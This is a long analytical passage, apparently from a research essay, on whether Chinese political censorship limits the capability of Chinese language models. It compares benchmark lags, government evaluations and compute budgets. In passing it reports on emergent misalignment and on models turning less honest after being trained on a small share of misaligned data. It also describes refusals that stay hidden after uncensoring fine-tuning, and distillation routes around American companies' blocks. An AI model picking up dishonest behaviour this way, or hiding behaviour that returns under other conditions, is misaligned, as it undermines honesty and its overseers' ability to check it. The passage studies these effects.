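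R1 does not fit this account neatly, because emergent misalignment usually appears across unrelated tasks, whereas R1's code got worse only when the prompt contained certain details. A simpler possible explanation is that the model uses some of its reasoning on the sensitive name, leaving less for security, but CrowdStrike did not test this. Either way, the damage is confined to prompts that touch on politics, which is far from a general limit on coding ability. It does contradict the strict form of the third version of the claim, that models lose nothing outside censored subjects.

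### Reasoning after the refusals are removed

If political training had made R1 worse at reasoning, undoing that training might restore some of the lost ability. The American search company Perplexity undid much of it in early 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* explains that Perplexity's experts listed about 300 subjects censored in China, and that the company fine-tuned R1 on 40,000 prompts about them, with factual answers and worked reasoning. The original model had censored its answers to about 85 per cent of sensitive questions, and the new one, R1 1776, censored none. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that the new model performed about as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning.

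Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* gives detailed scores for two smaller models built on Meta's Llama, one distilled from R1 and the other from R1 1776.

| Test | Distilled from R1 | Distilled from R1 1776 |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship of Chinese subjects | 80.53 | 0.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 70 | 70 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.5 | 94.8 |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 65.2 | 65.05 |
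| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 88.52 | 88.40 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 84.55 | 84.83 |

Censorship almost disappeared, and no other score moved by more than 0.3 points. The full-size models also scored within a few tenths of a point of each other, except on AIME, where *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports 80.96 for the original model and 79.8 for the new one. The paper may have swapped these two scores, because Epoch AI lists 79.8 for the original.

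These results are good evidence that political refusals do not hold back a model's reasoning. They can't rule out a loss that 40,000 corrective examples would not repair, such as the loss from using computing power for political training instead of mathematics. The refusals had not completely gone, either. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that when the smaller R1 1776 model was compressed to 8 bits per parameter, which reduces the memory it needs, it refused ten groups of topics that the uncompressed version did not refuse. Perplexity's fine-tuning had apparently hidden some of the censorship without erasing it, so R1 1776 is not quite the model that DeepSeek would have made without political training.

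### Honesty on other subjects

A censored model might also become less truthful about non-political subjects. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* argues, by analogy with emergent misalignment, that models trained to deny having preferences or inner states will report less faithfully on themselves in general. It cites a finding that honest behaviour fell by over 20 per cent when as little as 1 per cent of the training samples were misaligned. The paper did not test political censorship, so applying its argument to Chinese models is conjecture.

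The evidence from censored models is mixed. Qwen3 can recognise its own falsehoods, which suggests that its training changed what it says more than what it knows. But when Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 on ordinary chat questions with answers written by DeepSeek, it became less honest about censored subjects, whereas the standard answers to the same questions made it more honest. This hints that dishonesty can spread through harmless-looking text, but the test used only ten questions and measured honesty only about the censored subjects. None of these studies compared how truthfully R1 and R1 1776 answer questions unrelated to China, though both models are free to download.

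## Benchmark records of Chinese models and of models trained mostly outside English

R1 and R1 1776 were trained on the same corpus, so comparing them cannot show whether a different corpus would have made a better model. The ideal test would compare two equally large models, one trained almost entirely on Chinese text and the other on English, but nobody has published such a pair at the size of today's leading models. Developers have trained a few smaller or older models mostly on languages other than English, and several organisations now track how far Chinese models trail American ones.

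### Models that learned little English

WeLM, WeChat's mostly Chinese-language model, was trained on just over 300 billion tokens, about as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. It matched Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which is about 25 times as large, on Chinese tests. Su and colleagues attribute this to careful cleaning, a better balance of sources and more training text. They compared WeLM almost entirely with other Chinese models, so the result shows that cleaning matters but not what the model lost by training on so little English.

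*GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of 130 billion parameters that a team from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu trained on about 200 billion tokens each of Chinese and English. On the academic questions of MMLU, it scored 0.9 points higher than the English-heavy GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage, it scored 80.2 per cent and beat Google's PaLM, a model four times its size.

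The LAMBADA result probably owes more to the model's design than to its corpus. GLM-130B can use the text on both sides of a blank, and when the researchers limited it to the text on the left, it did about as well as GPT-3. GPT-3 was also two years older. Still, a model with half the usual share of English in its training data kept up in English with one trained mostly on English. In Chinese it easily beat ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which had twice as many parameters.

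The best-documented model trained mostly on Chinese text is CT-LLM, which has 2 billion parameters. Du, Yu and colleagues built it to challenge the habit of starting from English (*Chinese Tiny LLM*, 2024). Its training corpus was 67 per cent Chinese (840 billion tokens) and 25 per cent English (315 billion), and the rest was code (99 billion). The table compares its scores with those of similar-sized models. The CT-LLM team measured all the scores. Random guessing would score about 25 on the two sets of academic questions.

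| Model | Academic questions in English (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) | English quiz questions (TriviaQA) | Academic questions in Chinese (C-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-LLM (2 billion parameters) | 37.1 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 21.0 | 36.8 |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | 25.9 | 5.4 | 8.5 | 31.3 | 26.2 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | 41.8 | 22.1 | 9.2 | 46.4 | 31.3 |
| StableLM (3 billion) | 45.4 | 10.9 | 15.9 | 50.5 | 31.7 |
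| Qwen1.5 (1.8 billion) | 47.1 | 35.1 | 18.9 | 31.2 | 59.4 |

CT-LLM scored lowest on English quiz questions, as expected from the experiments on cross-lingual facts. It did better in Chinese than the three Western models, but only by five to eleven points. It was near the bottom in mathematics and coding, but so was TinyLlama, which was trained almost entirely on English and code. TinyLlama was trained on about 3 trillion tokens, so by Takase and Honda's measure (parameters multiplied by tokens) its training took about a third more compute than CT-LLM's. It still scored lower than CT-LLM on English academic questions, mathematics and coding.

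Qwen1.5 beat CT-LLM on every test, including the Chinese ones. Alibaba did not disclose the mix of languages in its training data, but Takase and Honda estimate that its successor, Qwen2.5, was trained on nearly five times as much English as Chinese. Both developers worked under the same censorship, yet the gap between their models is wider than most of the gaps between CT-LLM and the Western models. The scores also need some caution, because at least one test must have gone wrong. Du and colleagues recorded a coding score of 0 for Microsoft's Phi-2, which is good at code.

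Few developers outside China have moved further away from English training text. In 2021 the Korean company Naver trained HyperCLOVA, an 82-billion-parameter model, on about 560 billion tokens, almost all Korean, and tested it on Korean tasks. For its 2024 successor, Naver switched to a roughly even mix of Korean, English and code. The Russian company Yandex trained YaLM, a 100-billion-parameter model released in 2022, on text that was about three quarters Russian. Jais, a 13-billion-parameter Arabic model from 2023, was trained on about twice as much English as Arabic, even though its developers used the Arabic text more than once.

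Few models have been trained mostly outside English, and all of them are either small by current standards or several years old. Even the Japanese model LLM-jp-3 seems to have been trained mostly on English, which Takase and Honda estimate made up 63 per cent of its corpus. Nobody knows how well a frontier-sized model would perform if four-fifths of its corpus were Chinese. The leading Chinese models don't settle this, because the only family whose language mix anyone has estimated was trained mostly on English. Their results can show how far developers working under strict censorship have come by mixing languages.

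### The gap in months

The simplest way to measure how far a model trails the frontier is to find how much earlier the best available model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a single index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

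These figures depend on the day of measurement, because the lag grows by one day each day until a new release cuts it. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Customers had been able to use the model over the internet since 23 October, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and counting from that day would make the lag 52 days. Willison also reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index at the time, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

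Lags measured at release are easier to compare over time. On Raschka's scale, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026, and K3.1 Pro 64 days. The Chinese lag halved between R1 and K3.1 Pro even as American models kept improving, whereas a hard ceiling would have made it keep growing. Four releases are too few to establish a trend, and a one-month delay to a single launch would change the pattern.

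Other measurements show a steadier gap. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged scores on four benchmarks and found that in December 2024 DeepSeek V3 almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier, with 94.1 against 95.5. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into its own index, found in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed by an average of three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points. The best open-weight models of 2026 were mostly Chinese, so these averages are useful evidence of how far Chinese models trail, although some Chinese companies also sell models whose weights they keep private.

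### American and British government tests

Governments have tested the same models and usually found a wider gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, has evaluated Chinese models since 2025. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model up to then, but still behind the leading American ones. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI (2026)) put it about eight months behind.

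CAISI borrowed its method from the statistics of school examinations. It treats models as pupils and benchmark tasks as questions, and assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that fit all the results best. Tasks that every model solves do little to separate the models. CAISI converts ability into points, so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by

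10^(460/400) ≈ 14

so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. To turn points into months, CAISI looked for an older American model at V4 Pro's level. The closest was GPT-5, which had come out about eight months before.

DeepSeek's own tests had placed V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. DeepSeek's and CAISI's results can both be correct, because the tests differ. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its report, while CAISI fixed its list before it saw any results and included non-public tasks, which a developer can't train on. CAISI also ran the model on its own servers and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the difference. CAISI is not a neutral party, because it is an American agency that checks on a rival country's products, but it published its scores for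 each test.

*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also found a larger gap on private tests. Across 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The post found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025, which conflicts with the narrowing on Raschka's index.

In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* placed the model, made by the company formerly called Zhipu, at the overall level of GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. The gap was smaller in hacking, where GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model only four months older. This is consistent with *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in which Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and found a hacking gap of 4 to 7 months. The institute had measured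 a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 had reached the level in hacking that closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

| Date of estimate | Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | about 8 months |
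| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 3 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo (American), general index | 6 months |

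Kimi K3's July 2026 results show how much the choice of test can matter. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported an overall hacking score of 32.2 per cent for K3, against an average of 76.2 for the top American models. CAISI warned that its estimate of K3's ability was less certain than usual because it came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

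### Scores by kind of test

The table compares CAISI's results by subject for two Chinese models with those for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper American model. All figures are percentages. CAISI reported scores on the abstract puzzles for only some of the models.

| Kind of test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100 | 90 | 99 | 97 |
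| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 96 | 87 | 91 | 90 |
| Fixing public software (SWE-bench Verified) | 81 | 73 | 75 | 74 |
| Rewriting programs, private test (PortBench) | 78 | 41 | 42 | 44 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 71 | 32 | 39 | 32 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | | | 46 |

In mathematics the two Chinese models are almost level with GPT-5.5. The leading models now get nearly everything right on these tests, so similar scores are weaker evidence of equal ability, and a harder test might separate them. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

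The largest differences are in long coding tasks, hacking and abstract puzzles, which have nothing to do with the subjects that censors police. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language, working from files that contain no politics. Censorship could cause a shortfall of more than thirty points there only through a general effect on reasoning, and neither the filtering experiments nor the comparison of R1 with R1 1776 showed one.

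GPT-5.4 mini is the most useful comparison in the table. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within three points of it on science, both coding tests and hacking, and seven points higher in mathematics. An American model trained on uncensored text therefore has nearly the same strengths and weaknesses, including the steep drop from the public coding test to the private one. Lower spending by the developer may explain this pattern, though OpenAI does not publish what it spent on either model.

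### Factual recall and culture

A censored corpus should do the most damage to a model's knowledge of facts, which is also where the language of the question matters most. DeepSeek's January 2025 technical report on R1 gives scores on C-Eval, SimpleQA (short factual questions that OpenAI wrote in English) and Chinese SimpleQA (a similar set by researchers at Alibaba).

| Model | English facts (SimpleQA) | Chinese facts (Chinese SimpleQA) | Chinese academic questions (C-Eval) |
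|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 58.7 | 76.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.4 | 55.4 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 24.9 | 68.0 | 86.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 30.1 | 63.7 | 91.8 |

V3 was 13 points behind GPT-4o on English facts and 9 points ahead on Chinese ones. This matches what Gaber and colleagues and Oji and colleagues found in small models, where most facts learned in one language didn't transfer to others. The Chinese score also shows that V3 learned more about the subjects of Chinese SimpleQA from Chinese text, censored or not, than GPT-4o had learned. But the test was written in China, and its writers had little reason to ask about June 1989, so a high score doesn't show that V3 knows what the censors delete.

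R1 gained on English factual questions but lost four points on Chinese ones. DeepSeek attributed the drop mainly to safety training, which made the model refuse some questions, and said R1 would otherwise have scored over 70 per cent. By that estimate, safety training lowered the score by at least six points. It is unusual for a Chinese company to publish an estimate of how much refusals lower a model's score. DeepSeek did not say which questions R1 refused, and safety training covers much more than politics, so political censorship could account for none, some or all of the loss.

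Chinese models do even better on culture-specific tests, but a high score does not measure the same thing on every test. C-Eval takes its questions from Chinese school, university and professional examinations and includes subjects such as Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought, where training on a lot of official text helps. Chinese models lose their advantage on questions about cultures outside China, as Qwen2.5's results on Japanese culture show.

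Limited computing power can also cause a gap in English factual knowledge. A model needs many parameters to store rare facts and many passes through varied text to learn them, and both require computing power. DeepSeek admitted in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model's knowledge of the world was less broad than that of the leading closed models. It attributed this to using less computing power in training and said it planned to close the gap by scaling up pretraining.

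### Computing power

A small shortage of computing power is enough to produce a gap of several months. Suppose that the compute used to train leading models grows by a factor of g each year, that every lab is equally skilled, and that ability depends only on compute. A lab that is L months behind then has the compute that the frontier had L months ago, and the frontier's advantage is

advantage = g^(L/12)

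If g is 5, roughly the growth rate up to 2024, a three-month lag corresponds to a compute advantage of 1.5 times and an eight-month lag to 2.9 times. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of the frontier's compute should be about 17 months behind.

The real difference in compute seems to be larger than the one needed to explain the observed gap. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American computing power might exceed China's by one or two orders of magnitude. He added that American labs could put much of their compute into next-generation research, while Chinese labs used most of theirs to serve customers. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. On the simple formula, even a tenfold difference in compute, the low end of his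 estimate, implies a lag of 17 months, two to six times what the tests have measured.

The formula is crude, and Chinese labs may have closed part of the difference through better engineering, distillation or both. But the handicap in computing power that Justin Lin describes would predict a larger frontier gap than the one observed, so censorship isn't needed to explain it. Censorship could still add to the lag if engineering skill offsets more of it than outsiders can see.

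Other lab leaders have given the same explanation. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company, but the embargo on advanced chips was. The head of a Chinese company is unlikely to publicly name censorship as his main obstacle, so these leaders' silence about it proves little. Their complaints about chips are better evidence because they match how the companies behave. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

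Moonshot's next release comes closest to an experiment. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the new model as built on the same base as K3, with the difference mainly in post-training. Moonshot said it had spent substantially more computing power on reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task, and had reworked its software so that extra compute gave steady returns. The lag behind the frontier at release fell from 95 days to 64. If the base is the same, the model moved closer to the frontier with the same pretraining corpus, censored or not, so the corpus was not what held K3 back in the summer of 2026. Part of the gain could come from the timing of American releases, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on its own schedule.

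### Money, tuned scores and withheld models

Money is hard to separate from computing power because labs spend most of their money on chips and electricity. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Nathan Lambert estimates that open models have always trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 18 months, and he finds it remarkable that labs with far smaller budgets have kept the gap so stable. His range is wider than the others in this section, partly because it includes the years when the gap was largest. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he argues that the race will depend in the long run more on economics than on ability, since companies need revenue to pay for the next model. CAISI notes that Z.ai took in $105 million in 2025, although investors valued it at about $65 billion by July 2026. Liang's remark that money was no obstacle may hold for DeepSeek,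 which grew out of a hedge fund, but not for companies that depend on outside investors.

Tuning models to public benchmarks can change the size of the measured gap but cannot cause it. If Chinese developers train harder on the kinds of problem that appear in well-known tests, their models will look better on those tests than they are, and the true lag will be closer to the 8 to 10 months that the LessWrong post found on private benchmarks. A larger lag would leave more for censorship or other factors to explain. But some of the drop on private tests occurs because those tests are also harder for some American models. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, for example, scored 87 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 61 per cent on PortBench, a private test.

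Withheld models can make estimates of the American lead too low or too high. Raschka points out that American labs may have had stronger models in private use before Chinese ones caught up with their public models, which would make the real gap longer than his figures. CAISI's July tests included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, and it scored 80 on PortBench, about twice GLM-5.2's score. For its tests of ability, CAISI also used versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would have seen weaker results in hacking.

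Some Chinese models are also weaker in their released versions than they were in the lab. According to Maier, Moonshot measured how well K3.1 Pro could write working exploits and deliberately reduced that skill before release. A low hacking score for K3.1 Pro would therefore reflect a safety decision as well as limits on what Moonshot could build. The same applies to tests in any field where a company holds its model back, which is another reason not to treat the hacking gap as a measure of the overall gap in capability.

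### American open-weight developers and countries without censorship

Some American companies, including Amazon, publish their models' weights as most Chinese labs do, but face no political censorship. On Raschka's index, the best of these American companies was about three months further behind the frontier than Moonshot in December 2026. If developers mainly needed access to uncensored text, Amazon should have been ahead. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 came out 71 days behind the frontier, and Chinese open models had yet to match it. Chinese censorship was in force throughout, so something else must explain why Chinese labs later took the lead among open models.

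The comparison is flawed because the strongest American teams keep their best models closed, so Ergo is not the best that American developers can do with uncensored text. With 1.1 trillion parameters, it is also less than half the size of K3.1 Pro. Amazon may also care less about topping the rankings than Moonshot, which relies on high scores as its main form of advertising. The result shows that strict censorship need not put a lab behind every uncensored rival of the same kind, but it doesn't show how good Moonshot's model would have been if China had no censorship.

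Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union let people publish far more freely than China does, but none of their companies produced a leading model in any of the measurements above. France came closest in December 2023, when Mistral released Mixtral. SemiAnalysis credits that model with momentum towards the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI's next models soon surpassed. Freer publishing is evidently not enough to produce a leading model. But these countries also have smaller home markets and less money for chips than China or the United States, and most of their languages have less text than Chinese, so their lack of a leading model doesn't show that censorship is harmless.

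No two countries have similar money, chips and engineers but different rules on speech, so comparing countries cannot cleanly isolate the effect of censorship. Comparing periods within China cannot either. The United States imposed its main restrictions on advanced chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Chinese companies have built chatbots under both censorship and chip restrictions from the start.

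## What would falsify the ceiling claim

A three-month gap between Chinese and American models is compatible with every version of the ceiling claim unless its supporters say beforehand how large the gap should be. To make the versions testable, assume that a Chinese lab has as much computing power and engineering skill as its rivals, so that a shortage of chips can't excuse a failed prediction. Assume also that researchers have removed the model's refusals, as Casademunt and colleagues partly did with honesty training, so that the tests measure what it knows. The four versions then lead to these predictions:

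| Version | Frontier gap at equal compute | Scores by subject | Progress if foreign models or text were cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | Keeps growing | Level off everywhere, including mathematics and coding | Stops sooner, at a lower level |
| Slower or costlier progress | Steady and above zero | Behind by some months everywhere | Lag grows, then steadies |
| Weakness only in censored subjects | None in mathematics or coding | Lower on politics and recent history, even in large models | Censored subjects suffer most |
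| No measurable effect | None | No difference | No worse than for an uncensored country that lost the same access |

The last column needs a comparison country because losing foreign text would hurt any developer. A Japanese lab without English text would struggle too, so a Chinese slowdown would point to censorship as a cause only if it were worse than the slowdown elsewhere.

A small slowdown is hard to distinguish from none. If compute at the frontier grows fivefold each year, a lab that needs 10 per cent more compute for the same score because of censorship falls only three weeks behind, and a single delayed launch can change the gap by more than that. Anyone who claims that censorship slows progress should therefore state the smallest effect they expect. Needing 50 per cent more compute would put the lab three months behind, which is a large enough lag to look for.

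### Two models, one censored corpus

The cleanest test is to train two models with the same design and compute, one on an ordinary multilingual corpus and the other on a censored copy. Researchers could apply China's national standard as written, dropping every source that fails the 5 per cent rule and filtering the rest. They should replace the deleted text with permitted text, so that both models are trained on the same number of tokens. A third model, trained on the censored copy without the replacement text, would show how much the smaller corpus matters.

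Nobody has published this test for political text, but Marosi and Antal have shown that it does not require full-size models. They measured how withholding examples delayed six skills in models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters, then predicted the delays in 7-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.058 nats. A team could train many small pairs of models and a few larger ones. It would need several pairs of each size because results vary by chance between runs. When Marosi and Antal withheld most of the training signal for country capitals, the effect differed between two 7-billion-parameter runs by about 0.31 in log odds, enough to raise a probability from 50 to 58 per cent.

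The cost is moderate. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a 7-billion-parameter model that reads 2 trillion tokens needs

6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² operations

One run would take about 156,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip at about half its peak speed, which would cost about $310,000 at $2 an hour. Three pairs of runs would cost a little under $2 million.

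If the censored models did worse in mathematics and coding by more than chance variation between pairs would explain, the idea that censorship weakens models only on censored subjects would be wrong. If they did worse only on Chinese politics and history, a general effect of deletion would become much less likely. The test can't include posts that people never wrote for fear of the censors, and its 7-billion-parameter models are far smaller than frontier models. A further pair, with one model trained only on Chinese text, could simulate the loss of foreign text, which has not happened because the national standard allows foreign data.

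### A Chinese model in the lead

A Chinese model that led on independent tests would refute the hard ceiling claim, whatever its developer's computing power. The lead should be on a broad index that includes private questions and should last for months, because the ranking changes quickly. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October 2026, it was three points behind the leader on the main Artificial Analysis index and two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, as Willison noted. By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap had been 12 points before the release, so it narrowed and widened again within six weeks.

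Chinese models have already led by one measure but not by another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that the performance gap between US and Chinese models has "effectively closed" and that the two countries' models have traded places at the top several times since early 2025. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed continuously since 2023, by 4 to 14 months.

One reason for the disagreement is that the Stanford report draws on Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points there and Alibaba's had 1,449. If 400 points mean tenfold odds, as in CAISI's ratings, people would prefer the Anthropic model's answer

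1 / (1 + 10^(−54/400)) ≈ 58%

of the time. Two models can be that close in conversation and still be months apart on long programming tasks. No Chinese model has yet held a lasting lead on a broad index, but the test needs no special arrangements, because independent evaluators run it with every release.

### A gap that widens while compute converges

The ceiling claim would gain the most support if the capability gap between the two countries' models widened while their computing power converged. So far something closer to the reverse has happened, with the gap between open and closed models staying fairly stable even though American labs have more compute.

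The test must also specify which subjects it covers. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, compared open and closed models on 18 benchmarks. The open models' lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while their lag on most of the other benchmarks had grown moderately, and the average had stayed just under five months. The ceiling claim would therefore appear to be failing if the test covered only coding, but might appear to be coming true if it covered most of the other benchmarks.

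Outsiders would also have to know how much compute each lab used, which companies seldom disclose. In *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters predicted when a Chinese developer would match a Western training run of 10²⁶ operations, about five times the compute of GPT-4. The question closed to forecasts in January 2025 and may not be settled until 2030.

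### Stricter enforcement of the data rules

If the Chinese regulator began to audit training data and punish violations, researchers could compare models trained before and after the change. If censorship imposes a hard ceiling or a general slowdown, labs that started pretraining after the change should fall further behind than their chips explain. If the damage is confined to censored subjects, only scores on those subjects should drop.

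The lags that Raschka measured at release show no slowdown since the national standard took effect in November 2025. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro both came out closer to the frontier than DeepSeek-R1, which was released before the standard. This is weak evidence, because outsiders don't know how strictly the regulator enforces the rules, and K3.1 Pro reuses K3's base. The test will become feasible if the regulator publishes its penalties or a lab discloses what it deleted.

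### An effective block on distillation

American companies tightened their defences against distillation in the summer and autumn of 2026, and for about two months Chinese labs released only smaller, faster models. Many people took this as proof that the labs depended on distillation. K3.1 Pro then came out, and She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese site ifeng, calls it the most direct counterexample to the theory that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation.

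It would be a good counterexample if the block had worked. But *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report from November, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. The report is based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe labs that switch automatically to another route when an American company blocks one, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) thinks that direct extraction may be simple to stop, but that buying other people's conversations with a model is much harder to prevent.

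Even a complete block on distillation would not isolate the effect of censorship. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic compute, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States. Besides distillation, the American part includes smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and returning staff, and research help from American models. Censorship affects only the data in the homegrown part. If Chinese progress slowed after a block, a shortage of domestic chips or skills would be as likely a cause as censored data.

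### Moving the claim

In 2023 sceptics doubted that a censored country's chatbots could compete at all. After DeepSeek-R1, it was easier to argue that Chinese labs can compete but cannot lead. Since the distillation allegations, sceptics can also argue that the labs cannot lead without copying. The American agencies describe distillation as "not merely a supplement" to the labs' strategy, which supports this argument, but they do not blame censorship in their advisory.

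Different people hold these positions, and nobody has to defend what Roach wrote in 2023. The ceiling claim becomes unfalsifiable when one person retreats from each position to the next and treats them as the same theory. "Cannot lead without copying" rules out very little. A Chinese model could beat every American one, and that position would survive if the model's developer had ever trained on an American model's answers. Almost every developer has done so by accident, because people post those answers all over the web. Even if copying were effectively blocked, a defender could still point to distilled text the lab had collected earlier.

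Supporters of the ceiling claim should state the test, the deadline and the acceptable excuses before the result is known. For example, they could make a prediction that a single model could refute, such as that no Chinese model will lead Epoch AI's index for three months in a row before 2029, even if its developer used at least half as much compute as the largest American training run.

People who expect Chinese labs to take the lead have also changed what counts as taking it. The *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted in 2025 that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. The report's page explaining the forecast, *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, said that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar" and that the lead should survive routine updates. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) nevertheless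 graded the forecast a hit because Kimi K3 had reached first place on Arena's web development board. The grading note acknowledged that this was one task and not overall supremacy. According to Benaich's summary, *The State of AI Report 2026* (2026), that year's edition calls the frontier a three-lab race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### What would show that censorship binds

Those who reject the ceiling claim also have to say what would change their minds. Many of them attribute the gap to chips, which could explain a gap of any size as long as Chinese labs have less compute. This explanation can be tested only when a Chinese lab has as much compute as its American rivals. If chips are the cause, that lab should catch up within a generation or two of models. If it stayed three months behind on private tests through several releases, something other than chips would be holding it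 back. Censorship would then be a serious possibility, but so would poor engineering.

Censorship could also start to matter later, as public text runs out. Chinese developers can replace missing Chinese text with English as long as good, unused English text remains. Once every leading lab has trained on nearly all public text, new human writing and records that rivals can't obtain will matter more. A country whose courts stop publishing judgments and whose citizens avoid certain subjects will produce less of both. One sign of this would be Chinese models gaining less than American ones from each increase in compute, especially on tests of knowledge. Chinese models could instead gain more, because companies such as Tencent hold enormous amounts of private Chinese text that American labs can't obtain.

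Tasks that depend on knowing how societies work are another place to look. Mathematics and coding carry a lot of weight in current benchmarks, and they are the abilities that censorship is least likely to touch. Forecasting protests, local debt crises or unemployment in China requires the kind of information that officials suppress. Researchers could write several hundred forecasting questions about events after the models' training ended, half about China and half about other countries, and grade the answers by Brier score. This is the average of

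(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. If a Chinese model scored 0.21 on China and 0.17 elsewhere, and an American model of similar general ability scored 0.19 and 0.17, the Chinese model's extra loss on China would be

(0.21 − 0.17) − (0.19 − 0.17) = 0.02

These scores are invented. A reliable difference of this kind would show that something specific to Chinese models weakens their judgement about China. Finding no difference would not rule out an effect of censorship, because American models also learn from the censored Chinese web and might be equally bad. To check, researchers would have to compare both groups of models with human specialists on China.

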